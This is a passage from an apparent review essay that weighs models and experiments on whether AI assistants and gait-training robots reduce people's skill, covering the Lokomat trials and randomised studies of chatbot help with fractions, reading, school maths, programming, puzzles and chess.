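The figure of 0.85 comes from a simulation, not from the equations themselves, in which full skill remains stable until K reaches 1. The simulation has 100 people whose skill and delegation also fluctuate at random, so some become dependent below that point. Their average skill was 0.59 when K was 0.85 and 0.16 when K was 0.90. They started with a skill of about 0.8, so the threshold may partly reflect the point at which the AI became better than they were. Changing the rates and the range of work moved the threshold between about 0.82 and 0.92.

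The claim that the loss is practically irreversible is weaker still. Park and colleagues state that a person who has lost all skill would need about 2,000 time units without AI to regain half of it. Solving their first equation with their values (α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01) gives about 92 time units, because relearning speeds up as skill returns. Elsewhere, the paper reports a recovery time of about 78 for the same ε.

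Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis and give two predictions that could test it. As AI improves, unaided skill should drop suddenly rather than gradually, and people who have become dependent on AI should recover poorly after losing access.

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which unaided work moves a person's skill towards 1 and AI use moves it towards a floor. AI-assisted work also loses value as more people use AI, because their results become alike. The model can have a tipping point only if the loss of skill encourages AI use more strongly than this drop in value discourages it.

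In one worked example where skill can fall to zero, most people adopt AI once its benefit rises to 0.925 but return to unaided work only when the benefit falls to 0.325. If people kept 80 percent of their skill however long they used AI, the same settings would produce no tipping point. A skill that survives long disuse, as hand-flying seems to, would therefore be much less likely to collapse in this way.

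Frigerio and colleagues base the model's time scale on earlier research in which cognitive skills have half-lives of weeks to months without practice. They assume the other values. Researchers could rule out the predicted lock-in for a particular setting if they saw adoption and skill retrace the same path there as the benefit of AI rose and then fell.

The models differ most in what they assume about recovery. Park and colleagues, like Huang and Vishnoi, assume that people with little skill relearn slowly, while Frigerio and colleagues assume that skill returns as fast as it faded. Retention tests over the months after people stop using AI could show which assumption is more accurate.

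### When people choose to lose skill

Slacking is automatic, but people may also reduce their effort deliberately. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models a worker who adds effort until any more would not be worthwhile. In the simplest case, skill, AI help and effort add up. Suppose the worker stops at a total of 10. If skill supplies 4 and AI supplies 3, the worker adds 3 units of effort. If the AI improves and supplies 5, the worker adds only 1. The reduced persistence of some chatbot users could be a choice of this kind.

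In this model, better AI does not lower output if skill stays fixed and the AI never fails. If the AI sometimes fails, improving the help it gives when it works can lower average output, because people put in less effort and so produce less when it fails. If effort builds skill, even an AI that never fails can lower output in the long run, because better help raises what people produce at a given skill level but reduces their skill. Aouad and colleagues derive this long-run decline theoretically and do not estimate how often it happens. It would not occur if better AI left people's effort unchanged or if skill did not depend on effort.

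Employers may accept the loss too. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a decision-maker who sets how much a worker uses AI, weighing immediate productivity against the erosion of skill. As *The Capability Transfer* (2026) explains, the worker can end up worse off over a lifetime than without AI. This happens when the decision-maker plans over a shorter period than the worker's career, or when the firm ignores what the skill is worth to the worker. The result depends on unaided skill declining under years of heavy AI use. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) describes a related model by Bondi and Johnson, in which standard productivity measures can overstate AI's long-term benefit because they do not fully account for changes in skill.

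Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, separate how good an AI's work is from how often the AI fails. In their two-period model, a firm whose workers cannot leave pays for unaided practice only so that the workers can take over when the AI fails. If the AI never failed, the firm would have no reason to preserve their skill. When workers can change jobs, firms have another reason to preserve skill, because people prefer employers who help them build skills that other firms value. The model is purely theoretical. Evidence against it would be that, among workers who cannot easily leave, those at firms with very reliable AI get just as much unaided practice as those at firms with less reliable AI.

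## Trials of robotic gait training in patients

Rehabilitation clinics around the world have used the Lokomat, a treadmill robot made by the Swiss company Hocoma, since the early 2000s. Several trials have compared training in it with training with a therapist, and other studies have measured how hard people work inside it.

### How the Lokomat guides the legs

Cuffs and straps attach the patient's legs to the Lokomat's jointed frame, or exoskeleton, and a harness can carry part of the patient's weight. Motors at the hips and knees move the legs through a pattern based on the steps of healthy walkers. The ankles have no motors, but elastic straps can hold up the front of the foot so that it doesn't catch on the treadmill belt. A patient who cannot take a step alone can take many in one session, without a therapist having to lift each leg.

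Therapists use a setting called guidance force to choose how strictly the machine enforces the pattern. *Differences in muscle activity and temporal step parameters* (van Kammen, Boonstra and colleagues, 2017) explains that a setting of 100 percent forces the legs to follow the pattern exactly. At lower settings, a leg can stray some distance before the motors push it back. At zero, the motors only compensate for the inertia of the frame. In the standard mode, guidance force stays the same throughout the step, and the machine controls step timing even when guidance is low.

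### Muscle activity and energy use

Van Kammen and colleagues recorded the activity of five leg muscles in ten people who had had a stroke at least three months earlier and ten healthy people of similar age. Everyone walked at 0.56 metres per second, first on the treadmill alone and then in the Lokomat at 50 percent guidance. In the Lokomat, activity fell in four of the five muscles in both groups. It almost disappeared in the hip and calf muscles of the patients' weaker leg, which had already been underactive on the treadmill. The patients' steps became more even despite the lower muscle activity.

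Part of this drop may have been harmless. Some thigh muscles had been overactive on the treadmill, perhaps because patients were bracing an unsteady leg, and the frame made the bracing unnecessary. The elastic foot straps did some of the work of the shin and calf muscles. Nobody had told the participants whether to walk actively or let the machine carry them.

The guidance setting may matter less than whether the person walks in the machine at all. *The effect of asymmetric movement support on muscle activity* compared 30 and 100 percent guidance in 15 healthy young adults. At 1 kilometre per hour, full guidance lowered activity in four of eight muscles, but only for 1 to 14 percent of the step cycle. At 2 kilometres per hour, it affected one muscle at a single point in the cycle. Yet at that same speed, van Kammen and colleagues found large reductions in muscle activity compared with ordinary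 treadmill walking. In people with partial spinal cord injuries, softening the guidance did not significantly raise heart rate or muscle activity, but they participated more actively when they could also control the timing of their steps.

The 60 percent drop in energy use mentioned earlier comes from a study by Israel and colleagues (2006) of people with partial spinal cord injuries. The drop may depend on more than the machine, because van Kammen and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that instructions change how hard people's muscles work in the Lokomat.

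### The robot instead of a therapist

Hornby, Campbell and colleagues (2008), in *Enhanced gait-related improvements after therapist- versus robotic-assisted locomotor training*, studied 48 people who could still walk but had lasting walking problems after a stroke. Everyone had twelve half-hour sessions of treadmill training at similar speeds. In one group, the Lokomat guided both legs symmetrically. In the other, a single therapist helped by hand, only as much as the patient needed.

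Preferred walking speed rose by an average of 0.13 metres per second in the therapist group and 0.07 in the robot group. With 24 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.11. Patients who trained with a therapist also learned to stand for longer on their weaker leg while stepping, and those with milder problems gained the most speed. *Effect of exoskeleton-assisted Body Weight-Supported Treadmill Training on gait function* reports that the harness carried a similar share of body weight in both groups, 25 percent with the robot and 21 percent with the therapist, so weight support is unlikely to explain the result.

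Hidler, Nichols and colleagues (2009), in *Multicenter randomized clinical trial evaluating the effectiveness of the Lokomat*, found a larger gap in people at an earlier stage of recovery. Sixty-three patients who could walk slowly and had had a stroke within the previous six months completed 24 one-hour sessions of either Lokomat training or conventional gait training with therapists. After four weeks, walking speed had risen by 0.06 metres per second in the robot group and 0.18 in the therapist group. After eight weeks, the gains were 0.12 and 0.25. The therapist group was still ahead three months later, so the difference outlasted the training.

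Almost all of that gap opened in the first four weeks. In the second four, the groups gained nearly the same amount, 0.06 and 0.07 metres per second. If the robot had held patients back equally in every session, the gap should have kept growing. The trial also had weaknesses. The people who measured patients' walking knew which treatment they had received, and staff could have known which group the next patient would join. The researchers did not analyse all patients in their originally assigned groups.

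Reduced effort is only one possible reason why the robot groups did worse. In conventional therapy, patients practise walking on an ordinary floor, which is also how researchers test them, while the Lokomat steadies the body and removes much of the need to balance. Hornby and colleagues avoided part of this problem by putting both groups on a treadmill. But one group got help from a therapist and the other from a robot, and the therapist and robot adjusted their help differently, so the trial cannot separate the effect of too much guidance from the effect of having a therapist.

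Krishnan, Ranganathan and colleagues (2012), in *Active robotic training improves locomotor function in a stroke survivor*, argue that robotic training has had disappointing results because heavy guidance reduces effort and interferes with relearning. The muscle recordings make this plausible, and the guidance hypothesis would predict it. But those recordings come from single sessions with other people, so they can't show that the patients who worked less also improved less. Krishnan and colleagues' own evidence is the progress of one 52-year-old man who trained in a more permissive Lokomat while aiming his steps at targets.

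Hornby told HealthDay, in *Stroke Survivors Walk Better With Human Help*, that patients improved with either kind of help, so the robot also did not take away a skill they had. Those who trained in the robot gained less than they might have, which is closer to a partial failure to acquire a skill than to deskilling.

### The robot alongside a therapist

The results look different when patients use a machine as well as seeing a therapist. In *Electromechanical-assisted training for walking after stroke*, Mehrholz, Kugler and colleagues (2025) reviewed 101 randomised trials with 4,224 participants for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The review compared physiotherapy plus a gait-training device with physiotherapy alone or usual care. At the end of training, the odds of walking independently were 65 percent higher with the device (95 percent confidence interval 21 to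 125 percent), or about one extra independent walker for every nine people treated. Patients counted as walking independently if they could cover 15 metres without another person's help, with or without a cane.

Patients who used a device also walked 0.05 metres per second faster and 11 metres further in six minutes. Both differences were statistically significant, but the review concludes that the devices do not improve speed or distance, presumably because the differences are too small to matter to patients. By that standard, the therapists' advantage in Hornby and colleagues' trial, 0.06 metres per second, was also small, while their advantage in Hidler and colleagues' trial was more than twice as large, at 0.13 metres per second.

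The benefit for independent walking may last, but there is too little evidence to confirm it. At later follow-up, the estimated increase in the odds was almost unchanged, at 64 percent, but only eight trials with 569 people measured walking at that point, and the confidence interval ran from a 23 percent decrease to a 248 percent increase. Cochrane's *Do electronic or robotic gait-training devices help people walk better*, a summary for the public, adds that many of the trials were small or of poor quality and may have exaggerated the benefits.

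In *Repetitive locomotor training and physiotherapy improve walking*, Pohl, Warner and colleagues studied 155 people who had had their first stroke less than 60 days earlier and could not walk independently. Everyone received 45 minutes of treatment each weekday for four weeks, so extra training time could not explain a difference between the groups. One group spent 20 minutes of each session on a gait-training machine and the rest in physiotherapy, while the other spent all 45 minutes in physiotherapy. Six months later, 54 of the 77 in the machine group could walk independently, compared with 28 of the 78 in the other group. This is strong evidence that replacing some physiotherapy with machine practice can help, although two of the researchers, Pohl and Mehrholz, also worked on the Cochrane review.

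Schwartz, Meiner and colleagues (2009) found a similar pattern with the Lokomat itself. After six weeks, patients who had used it alongside physiotherapy were more likely to walk independently than patients who had physiotherapy alone. But among those who had become independent, the groups did not differ significantly in walking speed or endurance.

The patients' starting ability may explain much of the difference between these trials and those that favoured therapists. A machine can give people who cannot step unaided far more repetitions than they would otherwise get, but people who can already walk, like the patients in Hornby and colleagues' and Hidler and colleagues' trials, may let the machine do work they could have done themselves. Time since the stroke also seems to matter, because according to Cochrane, people in the first three months may benefit most. But timing cannot fully explain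 the difference, because Hidler and colleagues also treated people fairly early in their recovery.

Combining robotic training with therapist-led training also lets patients keep practising control of their own steps. The machine supplies repetition, and the therapist can work on balance, turning and walking over ordinary floor. In a trial where the machine completely replaces the therapist, patients lose this practice as well as the therapist's help.

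*The Effect of Robotic Assisted Gait Training With Lokomat® on Balance Control* describes a trial by Mayr and colleagues in which 16 stroke patients alternated between three-week blocks of conventional therapy and Lokomat training at 100 percent guidance. Those who had two blocks of Lokomat training and one of conventional therapy improved more on a scale of basic movement than those who had the reverse. With eight people in each group, the trial is weak evidence against the idea that rigid guidance necessarily prevents learning.

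### A rigid exoskeleton after spinal cord injury

In *Exoskeleton-based training improves walking independence in incomplete spinal cord injury patients*, Gil-Agudo, Megía-García and colleagues (2023) also used full guidance, but with a wearable exoskeleton in which patients walk across a room. They chose full guidance because there are no clinical guidelines for matching the setting to a patient's ability. Patients injured less than a year earlier had 15 half-hour sessions of either exoskeleton walking or traditional gait training, in addition to their usual rehabilitation. The researchers had planned for 48 participants but analysed only 21.

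After the training, the groups did not differ significantly in leg strength, walking speed or the distance they could walk in six minutes, all measured without the exoskeleton. But the exoskeleton group improved more on a 20-point scale of how much help a person needs to walk, such as crutches, leg braces or another person's support. The group's average score rose by 3.5 points, compared with 0.7 in the control group.

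That difference is less convincing than it looks, because the exoskeleton group had a lower average score before training (8.4, compared with 11.7 in the control group) and so had more room to improve. The paper calls the groups similar at the start, but the table meant to show this gives the exoskeleton group's score after training, 11.9. The patients' individual scores confirm that the group started at 8.4. The researchers did no later follow-up, so it is unknown whether the improvement lasted.

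Gil-Agudo and colleagues suggest that the exoskeleton improved patients' balance. It moved their legs but could not hold their bodies upright, so they had to steady themselves with crutches, a walker or parallel bars. If this is right, patients improved at the part of walking they still had to do themselves. This explanation is untested because the researchers did not measure balance or muscle activity.

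### How often robotic therapy does worse

Reinkensmeyer, who has developed rehabilitation robots for about 35 years, wrote in May 2026 that he knew of only two clinical trials in which robotic therapy did significantly worse than a comparison treatment. He described one as a study of an early Lokomat that did nothing to prevent slacking. The trials by Hornby and colleagues and by Hidler and colleagues both fit this description, and each found significantly greater gains in walking speed with therapists than with the robot. His count therefore seems to be at least one too low.

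The other trial, in which a robot moved patients' wrists while they remained passive, is probably a 2009 study by Hu and colleagues. That study compared two kinds of robotic therapy, and people with stroke improved more when a robot responded to their own muscle signals than when a machine moved the wrist for them.

Even with a third trial added, few trials have found robots significantly worse than therapists. This is consistent with the Cochrane review, in which most comparisons tested a device alongside physiotherapy. But the count reveals little about how often robots are slightly worse, because small trials can easily miss a modest difference. It also doesn't show whether a robot that demanded more effort would have produced better results in the many trials that found no difference.

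### How much support therapists choose

Therapists may give more robotic support than patients need. *Feasibility of an Intelligent Algorithm Based on an Assist-as-Needed Controller* (Laszlo, Munari and colleagues, 2023) compared the support therapists chose with the support set by an adaptive Lokomat controller in ten people with various long-term neurological conditions. The controller divides each step into 30 segments and adjusts the support separately for each. It starts at full support, reduces it from step to step and raises it again when the leg strays too far, much like the robot controller described in the previous section.

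For eight weeks, patients trained with the controller at least once a week, for five minutes on each leg. They then continued with ordinary Lokomat training, in which the therapist chose the guidance force. The controller gave all ten patients significantly less support than the therapists did.

Laszlo and colleagues suggest several reasons. Therapists tend to be cautious because, if guidance is too low, a misstep can trigger the safety mechanism and stop the machine. They also can't feel how hard a patient is working, which they could when they moved the leg by hand. The standard setting applies to the whole step, so it has to be high enough for the patient's weakest moment, whereas the controller can give more help at that moment and less during the rest of the step.

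The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much support the therapists added. Their instructions were to choose the level they thought best for the patient, not the lowest that would work. The controller also adapted support for only one leg at a time and kept the other at 100 percent. In the study of healthy walkers at 1 kilometre per hour, full guidance of one leg lowered the activity of some muscles in the other, so a patient could have received less support on the training leg without working much harder. Laszlo and colleagues, some of whom worked for Hocoma, did not test whether the controller prevented slacking or helped patients walk better than ordinary Lokomat training would have.

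## Randomised experiments that remove the AI assistant

In the Lokomat trials, every patient had help from a robot, a therapist or both, so the results could not show how patients would have done without help. In experiments with AI assistants, researchers can make that comparison by randomly assigning people to work with or without an assistant, then giving everyone the same test without one.

### Fractions with a chatbot that had the answers

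Liu and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind with 1,222 adults in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through twelve fraction problems, which grew from one step to three. About half had a side panel with OpenAI's GPT-5, which the researchers had given the solution to each problem. People with the panel could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The panel then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. People who had used the chatbot solved 57 percent of these and skipped 20 percent, compared with 74 percent solved and 11 percent skipped among those who had worked alone throughout.

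These figures exclude some participants, and the exclusion rule affected the two groups unequally. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, because they wanted only people who could do basic fractions. But people with the chatbot could solve the practice problems by copying its answers. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the AI group probably kept most of its weakest members.

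That imbalance could explain the entire result. If people like the 43 were equally common in the AI group, about 44 of them stayed in the analysis. If those 44 solved none of the final problems, the rest of the AI group solved about 75 percent, slightly more than the control group. Assuming they solved none is the extreme case, but the possibility makes the first experiment weak evidence of harm on its own.

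Liu and colleagues designed their second experiment, described earlier, to avoid this problem. They gave 667 new participants three easy problems before anyone had help, and excluded those who solved none. Together with the attention check, this removed 12 percent of the AI group and 13 percent of the control group. The gap in the final test shrank to 6 points, with the AI group solving 71 percent of the problems and the control group 77 percent. The difference in skipping (10 percent against 7) was no longer significant. The gap in problems solved was still significant (p = 0.019), and it remained among people who had solved all three easy problems.

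The better-controlled fraction experiment found an effect on problems solved of 0.20 standard deviations, less than half the 0.45 in the first experiment. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, puts the harm across Liu and colleagues' trials at about 0.42, roughly double that 0.20.

Even in the second experiment, the groups differed in more than access to the chatbot. The instructions strongly encouraged the control group to use pen and paper and to take their time, but gave the AI group no such advice. People who already have paper and a page of workings in front of them can more easily multiply two sums of fractions. This could account for part of the 6-point gap, and giving both groups the same advice would show whether it does.

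The experiment is unlikely to show deskilling, since adults do not forget fractions in 15 minutes. The results fit better with a mixture of missed practice and reduced persistence. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do, but they did not test either explanation. Testing participants again weeks later could show whether their reluctance to try was a temporary reaction to losing the chatbot.

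### Reading questions

The third experiment is the best evidence for reduced persistence. Liu and colleagues gave 201 people pairs of short texts from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and asked how the author of one would respond to the other. One group answered five questions with GPT-5 and the other answered them without it, then both groups answered three more alone. Among the 168 people in the analysis, those who had used GPT-5 got 76 percent of the final questions right and skipped 8 percent, while the control group got 89 percent right and skipped 1 percent. Both differences were significant. The researchers counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts in that time.

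Five questions can't teach an adult much about reading. The control group may have become more familiar with the format, since the practice and test questions were similar, but a 13-point gap seems too large for that alone. Reduced effort is a more plausible explanation. The extra skipping could account for up to about half of the gap, and hasty reading for some of the rest.

Two details weaken the result. The chatbot had the texts and the answer options but not the correct answers, which it did have in the fraction experiments. GPT-5 probably got most of these questions right, but this was not guaranteed. Also, only the control group was told to take their time, which could by itself have reduced their skipping.

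### A school chatbot that was often wrong

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested AI in ordinary mathematics lessons with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. Their paper, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, appeared in *PNAS* in 2025. An early version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes four 90-minute sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already covered, and students practised on problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both practice and exam counted towards students' grades.

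The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others also had an open chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4, that gave solutions on request. The remaining classes had a tutor built on the same model but instructed to give hints and never the full answer. For each problem, teachers had supplied the tutor with the correct solution and a list of common mistakes.

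During practice, students with only their books averaged 28 percent. Students with the open chatbot averaged about 42 percent (48 percent higher), and students with the tutor averaged about 65 percent (127 percent higher). In the exam, the classes without AI averaged 32 percent. Students who had practised with the open chatbot scored about 5 points lower (17 percent), while those who had used the tutor scored almost the same as the classes without AI. Given the uncertainty in these estimates, the true loss from the open chatbot could be 1 to 10 points, and the tutor's effect could range from a 3-point loss to a 2-point gain.

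The open chatbot did not work correctly. Bastani and colleagues asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, and it was right only 51 percent of the time. Most of its errors were faulty reasoning, and the rest were arithmetic mistakes. The students' lower exam scores could therefore come from learning wrong methods, which a more accurate chatbot would prevent.

Bastani and colleagues argue that the skill loss came mainly from copying. They compared problems on which the chatbot was usually right with problems on which it was usually wrong. The chatbot's reasoning errors sharply lowered students' practice scores, as expected if they were copying, but had no significant effect on their scores on the matching exam problems. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much, even though they should have been easier for students to catch. The most common messages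 to the open chatbot asked for the answer.

This is reasonable evidence that errors were not the whole cause. The same statistical model estimates that a chatbot that never erred would have lowered exam scores by 3.5 points, about two thirds of the overall loss, but the plausible range runs from a 9-point loss to a 2-point gain. The school experiment is therefore only suggestive evidence that correct help does harm.

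The experiment also cannot show why the tutor did no harm, because the tutor differed from the open chatbot in two ways. It had the right answers, and it withheld them. Separating the effects of such features requires an experiment that varies one at a time. The chess experiment in the next section does this by comparing AI that prescribes a move with AI that only directs the player's attention.

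Students who had used the open chatbot did not realise they had learned less, and those who had used the tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam.

The lower exam scores are best described as a partial failure to acquire the skill. Students had met the topics before but were still learning them, and the researchers had not tested each topic before the practice. The exam took place in the same session as the practice. A test at the end of term could show whether students later made up the difference through homework and revision.

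### A programming library nobody knew

Failure to acquire a skill is easier to identify when people start with no knowledge of it. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who regularly used the programming language Python but did not know Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. The engineers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, such as writing a timer that prints every second while other functions run. Half of them had an assistant based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which could see their code and write a full, correct solution to either task.

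Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50 percent, compared with 67 percent for those who had worked without it (p = 0.01). The AI group had not finished the preceding task significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned more because its members ran into errors and had to resolve them.

The assistant could give correct help throughout, so this experiment comes much closer than the school experiment to testing an assistant that works correctly. But the quiz covered concepts, reading code and finding bugs, which is the knowledge an engineer needs to check an AI's work. It left out writing code, partly to keep small syntax mistakes from affecting the scores, so it did not test whether the engineers could write a program with Trio by themselves.

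The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less when they hand a task to AI but disputes how much follows from that. He points out that about half of the AI group spent most of their time retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it. He calculates that the other AI users were 25 percent faster. Retyping did not help people learn, since those who retyped scored as low as those who pasted. He also wonders why the researchers chose GPT-4o when better models were available.

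Goedecke's more important objection is that people who learn less from each task may still learn as much over a whole job. If AI users learn 75 percent as much from each task but finish it in 25 percent less time, they can do a third more tasks and learn the same amount overall. This assumes that each extra task teaches something new, and the 25 percent time saving leaves out the slowest way of using the AI while keeping the whole control group. Goedecke himself suspects that nothing replaces working through code by hand. But one task and one quiz cannot show whether AI users learn less over a whole job, because nobody in the experiment could use the time they saved to do more tasks.

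The engineers also had little reason to learn the Trio library, as Goedecke notes. The researchers told them to work as fast as they could, although the engineers also knew that a quiz would follow, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research. An engineer who needed Trio for a real project might study it more carefully or pick it up over the next few weeks. A quiz after several weeks of such work would show whether the disadvantage from the first session lasts.

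### Puzzles with a perfect assistant

The logic-puzzle experiments used an assistant that was always right and, unlike the Trio experiment, tested people beforehand. The experiment described earlier, in which people paid a small price for each hint, was the second of two. The first, from *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 132 people to have no assistant, an assistant that revealed the position of one object, or an assistant that revealed the positions of three. Those with an assistant could ask for help once per puzzle during a 20-minute middle phase, and everyone worked alone before and after it.

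People who could see three positions did better while they had help, and afterwards performed about as well as people who had never had any. People who could see only one position gained nothing while they had help and did somewhat worse afterwards, although the latter difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.08) and could be chance. If more help always did more harm, people who saw three positions would have done worse afterwards than people who saw one. Wu and colleagues suggest that a single position interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier, and sometimes repeated information already in a clue.

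The larger hints may have affected people of different ability differently. In the final phase, the stronger half of the group given these hints placed 5.19 objects correctly per minute and the weaker half placed 2.63. In the group without AI, the figures were 4.82 and 3.36. The weaker half of the larger-hint group had asked for help on 37 percent of puzzles, compared with 22 percent for the stronger half, and had spent less of their time working alone first. Wu and colleagues conclude that informative help widened the gap between strong and weak. But they tested the gap in each group separately and did not test whether one was larger than the other, and each half contained only about 20 people.

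In the second experiment, with 124 people, Wu and colleagues varied the price of help instead of its content. People made an average of 6.7 requests when help was cheap and 3.3 when it cost nearly twice as much. The group with expensive help improved by an amount between those of the cheap-help and no-help groups. The difference between the cheap-help and no-help groups was already weak, and its p-value would be about 0.2 in the more usual two-sided version of the researchers' test.

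Together, these experiments provide a clean test of correct help and only weak evidence of harm. People improved on average with or without help, so any harm was a failure to acquire skill rather than a loss of existing skill. Each experiment lasted about an hour. Some people were slower after having help that was easy to get, and a test some weeks later could show whether they had learned a slower method or had less recent practice.

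### Answers, hints and the people who ask for them

Several of these studies report that the people who did worst afterwards were those who had let the AI do the work. It is plausible that using the AI this way caused their worse results, but random assignment does not support that conclusion, because the researchers randomised only who had an assistant, and participants chose how to use it.

In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 percent of the final problems. The 27 percent who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, almost the same as the control group's 77. The remaining 12 percent said they had not used the chatbot, and they solved 89 percent.

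That last figure shows why the comparison is not causal. People who ignored the chatbot had practised alone, as the control group did, yet they scored 12 points higher, so the chatbot's help cannot have caused the difference. They were probably more able or more determined to begin with, and people who ask for hints may differ from people who ask for answers in the same way. Researchers could test the effect of hints by randomly assigning some people to a chatbot that gives only hints.

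Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their participants' screens and identified six ways of using the assistant. Engineers who handed over the coding entirely finished fastest, in about 20 minutes, and averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Those who kept asking the AI to fix their code took 31 minutes and averaged 24 percent. Those who had the AI write code and then worked to understand it took 24 minutes and averaged 86 percent. These differences are large, but they come from only 26 people, or about four per pattern. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also points out that the engineers chose their own approach.

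In their first puzzle experiment, Wu and colleagues tried to deal with this problem by pairing each of 24 heavy users, who had asked for help on more than 40 percent of the puzzles, with someone who had performed similarly at the start and never asked for help. In the final phase, the heavy users placed 4.2 of the six objects correctly, compared with 5.0 for their matches, and took 116 seconds per puzzle instead of 78. Light users did about as well as their matches.

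However, people matched on a score may still differ in motivation. Of the 72 people who never asked for help, 30 could have asked but chose not to. If these 30 resembled the people who ignored Liu and colleagues' chatbot, they would have done unusually well with or without AI, and the comparison would exaggerate the harm from heavy use.

In the second puzzle experiment, continued reasoning predicted improvement better than the number of requests did. Each extra minute of independent work in the 20-minute phase was associated with about 1.5 percent higher accuracy and 2.5 percent faster answers later. Wu and colleagues caution that this too is only a correlation. People who enjoy puzzles may think for longer and also learn faster.

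### A day, two days and a week later

A few studies have tested people after a delay, and their results disagree. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners learned to program with or without Codex, an early OpenAI model that writes code. A day after the training, both groups were tested without Codex and did about equally well. The Codex group scored 61 percent when writing code and 60 percent when modifying it, compared with 63 and 59 percent for the other group.

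This analysis left out topics in which a learner had completed less than half of the training. The rule resembles the one in the first fraction experiment, because Codex could have helped weaker learners complete half of the training and so stay in the analysis. Including them would have lowered the Codex group's scores, which makes the absence of any loss more convincing.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a less favourable result for 55 students writing programs in C. Students who had worked without AI scored higher on a quiz about the material, both immediately and 48 hours later. One question asked them to recall a line of their own code. Immediately after the work, 85 percent of the students without AI and 48 percent of those with it recalled the line accurately. Two days later, the gap had narrowed to 65 versus 45 percent.

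By another measure, the gap had widened. The share of AI users who could not recall a single line of code rose from 24 to 41 percent, while it stayed at 4 percent among the other students. But students who could not recall a line may still have been able to write one. The students without AI had also worked nearly twice as long on one task, 11.4 minutes against 5.9, and this extra time with the code may explain some of their advantage.

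A randomised trial by Barcaui (2025), which Liu and colleagues cite, found a longer-lasting loss. Undergraduates who had used AI in their coursework later did worse without it. In contrast, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, by Contractor and Reyes, found an advantage for AI users. The review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* puts the initial advantage at 0.27 standard deviations in supervised tests of 211 people. It also describes an experiment with 117 people in which ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to how much the writers learned.

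The type of task may explain some of this disagreement. Contractor and Reyes's students were learning about an unfamiliar topic, and a chatbot can explain a difficult idea in several ways. Adults practising fractions already knew the method and mostly needed to carry it out, which the chatbot could do for them. Within Contractor and Reyes's AI group, the gains were concentrated among students who had asked for explanations, while those who had used AI to generate text lost their gains once the AI was removed. These students chose how to use the tool, so further experiments are needed to test whether the type of use caused the difference.

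## Experiments that vary how much help is given and who controls it

An experiment that gives an assistant to only some people can show that its users learn less, but not why. One explanation is that the assistant does work that people would otherwise have learned from. If so, the same assistant should do less harm when it leaves more of that work to them. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning how much help people get, or whether they can ask for more.

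### Chess with and without a help button

For *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025), Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani recruited chess-club members to train at home on a computer platform for 12 weeks. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, reports that the 216 participants had all trained for at least a year and that about half were 18 or younger. They received $10 and could earn bonuses of up to $150. The two Bastanis also worked on the Turkish school experiment.

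Participants played against a chess program set to their level. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, Poulidis's guide to the platform, the platform alerted them when they reached a critical position with a best move to find, without revealing the move. After they moved, it either confirmed that they had found the best move or showed them what they had missed and why it mattered. Everyone got these tips, and a randomly chosen half also had a button that revealed the best move at any time, with the idea behind it and a suggested continuation. Chess programs have long been much stronger than any human player, so the help was correct.

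Participants without the button improved by 64 percent and those with it by 30 percent, according to Poulidis's INSEAD Knowledge article *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that the gap was still there when the researchers tested participants again weeks later. The gap is therefore unlikely to be explained by the disruption of suddenly losing help, which can distort an immediate test.

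The size of the effect is harder to judge because all three accounts give the percentages without saying which measure of skill they refer to or how uncertain they are. The platform included both test games and quizzes, and a 64 percent rise in quiz scores would be a different achievement from a 64 percent fall in the severity of a player's mistakes. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar starting levels, so the finding that one gained about half as much as the other is more informative than either percentage alone.

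Both groups improved, so the button slowed learning without lowering either group's average below its starting point. The researchers did not randomly assign anyone to train without AI. Glessmer notes that the researchers also compared participants with students outside the study, who learned less than either group. But those students did not have the platform's extra practice or payments and may have been less keen, so this comparison can't show that the AI's tips helped.

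Participants used the button to ask for about 5 moves per game in the first week and 11 in the last, when they asked for one every three to four moves. The button improved their play in training games at first, but the other group eventually caught up even in those games.

Participants with the button also played 24 percent fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, this would have reduced a gain of 64 percent to about 49 percent. Less practice could therefore account for some of the gap, but less than half.

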